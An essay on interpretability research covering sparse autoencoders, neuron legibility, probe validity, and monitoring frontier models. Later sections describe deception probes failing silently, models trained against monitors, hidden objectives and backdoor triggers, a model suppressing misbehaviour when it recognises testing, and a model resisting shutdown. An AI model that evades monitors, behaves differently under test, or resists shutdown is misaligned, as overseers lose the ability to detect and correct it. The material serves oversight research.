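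Larger networks can represent more concepts with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the length of the vector. In the 1,600-number vectors of the largest GPT-2, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1 ÷ √1,600, or 0.025, so one active concept disturbs the reading of another by only about 2.5%. But the errors accumulate, and with 100 concepts active at once the typical error would be about 25%.

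*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, reported that small networks learned such arrangements from artificial data when the concepts were rare enough. It also noted that some neurons in real networks, such as curve detectors in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, each correspond to a single feature.

Superposition makes individual neurons hard to interpret. In the example, the first number is −0.5 for both a cat and a car, so nobody could tell them apart from that number alone. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated things polysemantic. A sparse autoencoder with three dictionary entries could describe (−0.5, −0.87) as "car", which is why researchers turned to autoencoders instead of reading neurons directly.

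However, a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. If two neurons store one concept along (0.71, 0.71) and another along (0.71, −0.71), the directions are perpendicular, so the concepts don't interfere, but the first neuron still responds to both.

### The record of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder reproduces activations only approximately. In a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing a single layer's activations with the output of one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

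A common way of scoring autoencoders made this damage look small. It starts from the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, and compares the autoencoder with the drastic alternative of setting the whole layer to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with autoencoder) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

If the loss is 2.0 originally, 2.5 with the autoencoder and 12 with zeros, the score is 9.5 ÷ 10, or 95%, even though a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 is severe for a language model. *SAEBench* (2025), a broader set of tests by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, found that gains on the usual measures didn't reliably lead to better performance on practical tasks.

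Readable features can be misleading. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights that had never been trained. The resulting features scored about as well on automated interpretability ratings as features from trained transformers. A random network still receives real text, so a feature can respond consistently to a certain kind of word even if the network does nothing useful with that word.

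In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues kept parts of the autoencoder random. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data whose true features the researchers knew, autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that sparse autoencoders had failed to help it detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on ordinary activations did almost perfectly, even on kinds of request missing from its training data. Probes limited to a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team gave autoencoder research a lower priority, and its December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a wider move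 away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks.

Autoencoders have done better at steering than early results suggested. In *AxBench*, a January 2025 comparison, they did worse than prompting and several simpler methods. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) then found that much of the problem was the choice of features. Some features respond to a concept in the input but hardly affect what the model writes. Discarding these made steering work two to three times as well, close to the performance of methods trained on labelled examples.

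So some autoencoder features control behaviour, but the random baselines show that an overseer can't treat a dictionary's readability as evidence that it lists what the network uses.

### Rereading the neuron for cats and cars

Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that made polysemantic neurons and superposition widely known. In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence, and that a network's own neurons and the connections between them are its legible building blocks.

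The best-known evidence was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers looked for something the two had in common. If the neuron detected sleekness, for example, snakes and ferrets should also activate it. *What are polysemantic neurons* describes how researchers generated many images that strongly activated such neurons and found only cats and cars.

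Cammarata thinks the fault lay in the method of generating images, in which an algorithm adjusts a picture until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. According to a Chinese summary of the essay (高, 2026, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*), the training data contained so many cats and dogs that the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's function. Cammarata's version keeps the algorithm closer to the way real photographs activate the network and also looks for what suppresses the neuron. The neuron turned out to respond to V shapes, including foxes' faces, flames and the jets from fireboats. Balls, wheels and round faces suppressed it.

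*Zoom In* also described a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, as if it were stored there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination. The new account is that the supposed dog neurons detect whether something faces the camera with two matching sides, as many dogs and cars do in photographs. This was the only such circuit *Zoom In* showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

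If the new readings are right, the field drew a general conclusion from two mistaken examples. Superposition could still occur elsewhere.

### From one image model to trillions of parameters

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with the same size and training data, but added design changes that other engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. Researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the original network's last layer. In the retrained network, Cammarata found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. In the smaller ones, a single neuron might respond to all cars, while in the larger ones separate neurons responded to particular kinds of car.

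高 describes an experiment in which Cammarata tried to force superposition by cutting a layer of 480 neurons to ten and retraining the network from scratch. Under the superposition hypothesis, the ten should have become jumbled. Instead, each covered a broader but still recognizable category. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

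The retraining changed the design but kept the same data, so it shows that legibility doesn't depend on data alone. But the data were photographs that people had taken and sorted into categories. The last layer feeds directly into a choice among those categories, so one would most expect to find human concepts there. The experiment can't show how a network would organize itself without those categories.

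The essay's evidence on language models is less complete. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. For the newer Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts the positive and negative values of each neuron as two separate "poles". By preliminary estimates, about 90% of these poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata says the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing.

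The essay also reports similar findings for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and says a companion paper will give details. The measurements in that paper, which followed in November, come from a model with 35 billion parameters. Readers therefore have much less evidence for the claim about the largest models than for the claim about InceptionV1.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Its most speculative part explains why some neurons still look mixed. In this account, called "recursive generalization", a neuron comes to detect new patterns during training, each related to one it already detects. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but the neuron looks mixed because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

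A long enough chain of sensible steps can connect almost anything. An example from 高 runs from yellow rapeseed flowers to broccoli. A chain that a researcher works out afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has a coherent function. Watching the neuron develop across checkpoints gives better evidence, and Cammarata reports seeing the pattern this way in every case examined so far. A description that predicts how a neuron behaves on new text would be better still.

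### Predicting what neurons do

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), includes such a test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its perceptrons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a neuron's description, a separate model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

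Random text makes this test fairly easy, because a description such as "mentions of Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded to every western state. In a second, harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

They also found that few neurons matter at any one step. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Having fewer neurons to follow makes it easier to trace a computation by hand, but inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that the result came from one model. The test also did not alter an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active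 neurons rather than 7.8%.

inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
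| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

A person reading one neuron per second would need more than three days to read the 286,000 neurons behind a single token of the largest Gemma. AI agents could do this faster, but the work grows with the model even if every neuron has a clear label. Bushnaq's warning that a small rise in loss can represent a large drop in ability also applies here.

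Other researchers have also found neurons more useful than the field assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that perceptron neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a perceptron using sparse features. It finds that many of these features closely follow a single neuron in the original perceptron, and so largely duplicate it.

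A neuron's contribution to the output may make more sense than the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Bible. In both cases it adds the token "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron is readable, but an overseer who saw only that it was adding "John" would not know whether the model's computation concerned passwords.

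Some evidence counts against the broad claim that networks in general are already clean. *DUNE* (2026) describes neurons in a 270-million-parameter Gemma model that no single description fits. One responds to mathematical notation and to everyday prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software. In experiments with 481 people and two image networks, Serre, Oliver and their co-authors (2024) got better results from dictionary features than from neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar result for AlexNet. These findings are compatible with Cammarata's narrower claim that older designs are messier, and AlexNet is older than InceptionV1.

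The residual stream could be hard to read even if individual neurons were legible. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that compression like that in the three-feature example probably occurs in the stream but not in the neurons. Compression is more useful in the stream because every layer has to pass information through the same limited space. Superposition everywhere would also create too much noise. On this view, sparse autoencoders may still be the right tool for the stream, which is what most of the probes and translators in earlier sections read. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, also expects different parts of a network to require different tools, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

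### Hilton, Potts and the reply

The essay got an unusually strong reception. The OpenAI employee roon called it an important moment in the history of science. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, also describes several objections.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who worked with Cammarata on the CoinRun study, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His estimate can be true even if 90% of neuron poles have one main job, because knowing what a neuron responds to doesn't explain how it works with others to produce an answer. Among 286,000 neurons there are about 41 billion pairs, and a computation may depend on much larger groups. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

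Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. He does not dismiss the field in general, and his August 2025 discussion paper, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, described rapid innovation and a fast-growing number of successes. His criticism of the essay fits its general theory better than its retrained image models, which anyone can browse online. Tigges and colleagues have since published measurements, but for only one language model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture.

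Cammarata said the news was good but limited and not a full solution, and acknowledged that some enthusiasts had taken the claims too far.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

If Cammarata's theory held for systems trained on rewards, it would be a serious answer to the concern, because a neuron that grows by small steps from something readable should stay readable whatever the training rewards. According to 高, Cammarata has also said that better models are easier to interpret. That contradicts the view Hubinger attributed to Olah, that models become harder to read near human level and beyond.

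Neurons would also be easier to follow through training than directions in the residual stream. In the earlier example, a 90-degree rotation of the activations made an old probe useless without changing the model's behavior. The same rotation applied to neurons would change what the network computes, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The simplest such function sets negative numbers to zero. It turns (3, −1) into (3, 0), which the rotation then turns into (0, 3). Rotating first gives (1, 3), which the function leaves unchanged.

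Researchers can therefore find the same neuron at each checkpoint without training a new dictionary. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out that they can repeat a direct reading at another checkpoint and compare the results. The neuron's function may still change, which would make an old label wrong.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) comes closest to such a comparison. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original. Other researchers had trained these models to misbehave in particular ways, for instance when a hidden trigger appeared. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining, and that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. But none of these models had spent a long time learning new skills from rewards.

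The main results of the essay and its companion paper do not compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. inneratom-ai compared models by size and family, and the objections from Hilton and Potts were not based on a before-and-after test either. The Qwen3-32B audit provides indirect evidence. According to Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, this model's training included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so most neurons can apparently be readable in a model that has had some reinforcement learning. But the audit covered only the finished model, which had first learned from an enormous amount of human text.

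The small Sokoban agent is still the best evidence that a network's parts can become legible without human data, because Taufeeque and colleagues could label most of its channels without an autoencoder.

Researchers could run the missing test with existing models by writing descriptions of a language model's neurons before reinforcement learning, then measuring how well those descriptions predict the neurons' activations afterwards. The Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of its OLMo models from before and after that stage, though their training is modest by the standards of the largest companies. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside those companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on their private designs. It is still untested whether systems shaped mainly by reinforcement learning also have the clean neurons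 found in today's open models.

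## Checking readings and keeping tools current

The last premise of the reply to the concern is that researchers can check a tool's readings by intervening on the model. Interventions have exposed errors, but they can also mislead, and a tool that passes a check on one version of a model may not work on the next. How much checking is enough depends on what people want the tools to do.

### Decodable and used information

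Information is decodable if a tool can extract it from a model's activations, and used if the model's behaviour depends on it. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is high when a comment is toxic, and the second is high when the comment is in French. If the later layers read only the first number, a probe on the second can still identify French comments perfectly. But researchers could set the second number to any value without changing the output, so the information is decodable there but not used.

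A good probe score may not even show that much, because a flexible probe can learn a pattern by itself instead of finding it in the activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. Researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be type 3 and "run" always type 1, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The labels mean nothing, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing them. The useful measure is then

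selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

In a made-up example, a linear probe scores 95% on the real labels and 65% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 30 points. A larger probe scores 96% and 92%, for a selectivity of 4 points. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but its accuracy is weak evidence about the activations because it could have learned almost any labelling.

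A control task can't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. That takes an intervention, which can give surprising results even for a very good probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model. They gave the model statements about cities, inventors, chemical elements and similar subjects, and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The probe scored 0.98 at separating true statements from false ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

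They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features, and ranked the features by alignment and by sensitivity. Alignment is how closely a feature's direction matched the probe's weights. Sensitivity is how much a tiny change in the feature would shift the model's output toward "True" or "False". The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, a small minority but well above the two or three expected by chance.

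The researchers subtracted sets of 16 features from the activations to see which features mattered. They counted how often the model's answer flipped and measured how far the probe's score moved.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and typical strength together | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Highest alignment | 6.1% | 16.4% |
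| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's score more than three times as far as removing those high in both rankings, but flipped only half as many answers. One reason is that alignment doesn't measure how strongly a feature is active. A feature's contribution to the probe's score is its strength times its alignment. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 4 contributes 1.2. Ranking by alignment alone would put the feature that contributes less first.

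Removing all of the probe's direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour. But about 82% of answers stayed the same, even though the probe reads that direction so accurately. Either most answers didn't depend on it at that layer, or other parts of the network compensated. The flips also didn't make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The results come mainly from one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one kind of behaviour.

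Tiwari and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the same activations, using four different settings. Its accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 features with the most weight changed so much that two of the versions had only about four in common. Similarly accurate probes can therefore rely on different information, and a refitted probe might keep its accuracy while switching to a less dependable cue.

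### Good reasoning or a finished answer

A feature can also track something that merely accompanies the property people care about. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried to find features for good reasoning by using the rewards from reinforcement learning as labels. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions.

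The researchers measured how well the method separated good solutions from bad, using a score that is near 0 when the two groups overlap and 1 when they are completely apart. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features and 0.79 with only the features that distinguished good solutions from bad. The second score made the method appear to work, but a high score was almost guaranteed because the researchers had chosen those features for separating the same 2,000 solutions.

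They then checked what the features might be tracking. A simple classifier given only the text of the solutions, not the activations, distinguished high-reward from low-reward solutions with a score of 0.75 on new examples, where 0.5 is guessing. Another classifier scored 0.70 using only three facts about each solution: its length, whether it closed its reasoning section, and whether it put a final answer in a box. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't separate the two groups at all.

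Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution is complete. Their numbers support a slightly broader conclusion, that it reflects surface features of the text. The score for the three facts varied widely between parts of the data, and the wording still scored 0.83 in cross-validation after they removed digits and answer formatting. Some of the difference could come from the subject or difficulty of the problems. Either way, an overseer could have learned much of the same information by reading the solution.

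This kind of mistake matters more when training rewards presentation. In Du and colleagues' small model, most of the measured gain came from putting answers in the required format. A feature thought to represent good reasoning could grow stronger throughout such a run while the reasoning stayed the same. Nagilla and colleagues have saved five checkpoints of another model so that they can follow features through training, but they have not yet applied an autoencoder to them.

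### Silent failure

Both studies examined a tool on the model it was built for. A tool can also fail silently, which means it stops working because the model has changed but still returns confident answers. This happened in the earlier example, where the rotated activations caused the old probe to label every comment harmless, and each result looked normal.

A probe for deception might flag 2% of a model's conversations before another round of reinforcement learning and 0.5% after it. The training may have made the model more honest, or it may have moved the relevant information to a direction that the probe doesn't read. Either change could produce the same drop, and a developer hoping for good news might not look further.

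Researchers may learn to recognize deception by studying past models, but a new model might deceive in another way, with a different signature. The podcast host Robert Wiblin described this worry in a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, adding that even if researchers understood 90% of what goes on in a model, the deception could be in the remaining 10%.

Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable.

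### Checks that could reveal it

Developers can look for silent failure in several ways, which differ in whether anyone has to know the right answer in advance.

| Check | What a bad result suggests | Does someone need to know the answer beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | The tool no longer describes the activations well | No |
| Planted facts | The tool misses something that researchers put there | Yes |
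| Interventions | The behaviour doesn't depend on what the tool reported | No, but someone must predict the effect |
| Agreement between methods | At least one method is wrong | No |

Reconstruction error is the easiest check to automate, because software can measure how well an autoencoder rebuilds new activations and raise an alarm if the error jumps. But a small error doesn't prove the tool still works, because a new concept may take up very little of an activation or look like a mixture of old ones. Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues at Google DeepMind write that they improved this measure during their autoencoder research without knowing how low the error needed to be, or what a given error meant for practical use.

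Developers can check a probe by testing whether new activations resemble those in its training data, since a probe doesn't reconstruct activations and so has no reconstruction error to measure. In the toy example, the first number ranged from 0 to 3 before the rotation and from −3 to −1 afterwards, so even a simple range check would have raised an alarm. Activations also shift when a model learns something harmless, so an alarm is a reason to retest the probe rather than evidence that it has failed.

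Researchers can test a tool more directly by training a copy of the model to have a particular flaw or secret, then seeing whether people using the tool can find it. In an exercise at Anthropic, one team trained a model with a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated the model without being told the objective, though the organizers had to know it. According to Amodei, several teams succeeded in an exercise of this kind, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

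If a tool finds all 20 planted flaws, its miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, because a tool with that miss rate would find all 20 about one time in 20. This estimate also assumes that real flaws resemble the planted ones. Smith and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only picks up explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", which could do very well on a test but miss a model that deceives strategically. Planting flaws also changes the model, so the tool is tested on an altered copy rather than the version people will use.

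Interventions don't require a known correct answer, but the same result can have several explanations. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda gives the example of a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, as if the researchers had replaced one fact with another. But if a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could also answer "Rome". The edit had apparently added a very strong association with Rome that outweighed the old one. Nanda warns that people who think they have removed dangerous knowledge from a model may likewise have only suppressed it, and suppression is easier to undo.

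The size of an intervention can also distort the results. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the features that ranked high on both their lists, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126 because the last features pushed answers the other way. Testing only the largest set would have led them to underestimate how much the features mattered.

Agreement between methods helps most when the methods fail for different reasons. If two monitors each miss 20% of cases and their misses are unrelated, they both miss the same case only 4% of the time. If both learned from the same labelled examples, they may miss the same 20%, in which case their agreement adds nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their findings on Claude Opus 4.6 with other interpretability tools and with changes to the prompt, which is a better check than comparing two translators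 trained in the same way.

The checks that need no answer key can therefore show that something has changed or that two methods disagree, but not how often a tool misses something. To measure that, researchers need cases where they know what the tool should find. Nobody could deliberately write such a case for a concept that people lack, like the nameless quantity in the pump network.

### What counts as keeping pace

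People who disagree about whether interpretability can keep pace often have different goals in mind. The most demanding goal is to explain a model's workings completely enough to rule out hidden aims. A narrower goal is to detect a few dangerous properties, such as deliberate sabotage, reliably and with known error rates. A more modest goal is to give investigators useful clues to problems that they then confirm in other ways.

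When a property is rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million conversations, 100 of them dangerous, it would catch 99 and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. A company could still use the monitor to choose which conversations to examine more closely, but it could hardly block users based on its alarms alone.

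In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had dropped full explanation as its main goal over the previous year. Smith and colleagues said they were disappointed with their progress and that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach. Autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Networks compensated when researchers removed a part, which obscured the results of interventions. Modern AI agents also write long chains of thought, call software tools and respond to people, which makes their behaviour much more complicated than a single pass through a network.

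The team now chooses a practical problem, finds a task that shows measurable progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. One example it follows is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because it recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers made the test usable again while understanding little of what was happening in the model. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to confirm that such behaviour comes from removing the awareness rather than from side effects of the intervention.

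One commenter on Smith and colleagues' post objected to the change of strategy, arguing that important discoveries come from curiosity and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance how their work would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The disagreement matters because clues may fail on the systems that people understand least. If so, somebody has to continue the deeper research, even if most teams don't.

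DeepMind's later work fits its new direction. With its probes for cyberattack requests in Gemini, it is trying to detect one property reliably. Nanda had said in the interview with Wiblin that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful, as one safeguard among several.

Anthropic has since moved the same way. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that its interpretability team had aimed to understand models fully, but now puts more weight on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought. Another reason is that AI systems have misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators want to know what the systems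 were "thinking" during them.

This change came only 20 months after Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the field's best-known timetable. In April 2025, he gave Anthropic the goal that interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He estimated that a full "MRI for AI" would take 5 to 10 years, which meant 2030 to 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By these estimates, the MRI might come three to nine years too late. Amodei hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use some of that time for interpretability.

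*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 response by someone who had once held a similar view, disputed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. So far the evidence supports the response. Anthropic now uses interpretability regularly, and its Frontier Safety Roadmap reports that all of the company's recent system cards include evidence from it. But Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese summary of Lindsey's update, reports that activation monitoring methods are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They can still catch problems that text monitors would miss.

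With 2027 less than a month away, Anthropic has produced useful clues but not the reliable detection that Amodei wanted. The public version of its October 2026 roadmap has no dated goals for interpretability. The company also retired its alignment goal in its current form while it considers which goals would be most effective. That goal was about making Claude follow its written principles, so retiring it doesn't mean Anthropic has given up on detection.

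Meanwhile, the systems these tools have to read are changing faster. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* reported that Amodei saw the growth as a warning sign and thought the industry needed to slow down. Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

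### Refitting the tools

If models change faster, developers have to refit or at least retest their tools more often. Fitting a small probe takes minutes on a laptop, while training the natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 took 576 processor-hours. Training a new one for each of 13 checkpoints, the number in Du and colleagues' study, would take about 7,500 processor-hours. Developers could avoid much of this computing by starting from the previous autoencoder, but autoencoders for the largest commercial models would need far more.

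Most of the effort in updating a probe is likely to go into labeling examples. Old examples remain useful if the concept hasn't changed, as with the rotated activations. But if a model has learned a new way to deceive, somebody has to find examples before a probe can learn to detect it.

Some tools avoid labels by using the model's own calculations. Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates how small changes to the activations at each layer would affect what the model does later. It averages these effects over many positions in a text to produce a single linear map for each layer, which researchers can use to read off concepts. In a preliminary report in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) sorted activations into clusters and fitted a map to each. They then combined the maps, mostly by discarding clusters that gave poor readings. The resulting lens found the intermediate steps of a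 model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. Researchers could recompute such a lens after each stage of training, but they would still have to check the new readings.

Refitting also makes it harder to compare models over time. If a developer replaces the probe whenever it updates the model, a drop in flagged conversations may come from either change. The developer can avoid this by keeping the old probe and running both on the same conversations. Suppose the old probe flags 10 conversations and the new one flags 40, including those 10. The other 30 are a good place to look for what the old probe missed. Du and colleagues' shared dictionary also made models comparable, but only after training was over, because it needed activations from all the checkpoints.

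### Letting AI systems do the research

Human researchers can't inspect hundreds of thousands of neurons for every new model, so AI agents may do much of the work of keeping tools current. Agents already describe neurons, name features and investigate deliberately corrupted models. Sina reports that Anthropic's agents have made early progress in locating the parts of a model involved in some alignment problems.

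Automation is the only one of these approaches that should improve as AI systems do. But agents are most useful where they can test many ideas against a clear score, and with a poor score they would produce mistaken explanations faster. An agent rewarded for separating good solutions from bad could have rediscovered the boxed answers in Nagilla and colleagues' data and mistaken them for good reasoning. Developers would need controls like that study's, along with planted facts that the agents haven't seen. An agent built from the model under investigation may also share its blind spots or its reasons to hide something.

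### Combining text and activations

Some problems need no new tool. Nanda told Wiblin about a model that seemed to resist being shut down. Nanda's team read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused and thought it should finish its task first. The team checked this reading with an intervention. They changed the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, and the resistance disappeared. Both the reading and the intervention were in plain text.

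Where the text is incomplete, activation monitors can supplement it, and Pachocki hopes for this combination at OpenAI. If a text monitor catches 70% of cases and an activation monitor catches 50%, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 85%. Their false alarms also add up. The combined catch rate falls as models write less. If the text monitor caught only 20%, the pair would catch 60%, and getting back to 85% would require an activation monitor that catches about 81% by itself.

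### Choosing readable designs

Developers could instead choose models whose reasoning is easier to read. This would reduce the work for every tool, but it may lower performance, as DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language did. Smith and colleagues see some progress on networks designed to be interpretable, but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most capable models.

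Rejecting changes that make a competitive design less readable may be more practical. Developers could, for instance, train a small looped model and a small ordinary one on the same tasks and plant the same facts in each. If their tools found fewer of the facts in the looped model, they could weigh that loss against the computation that looping saves before building the full-size version.
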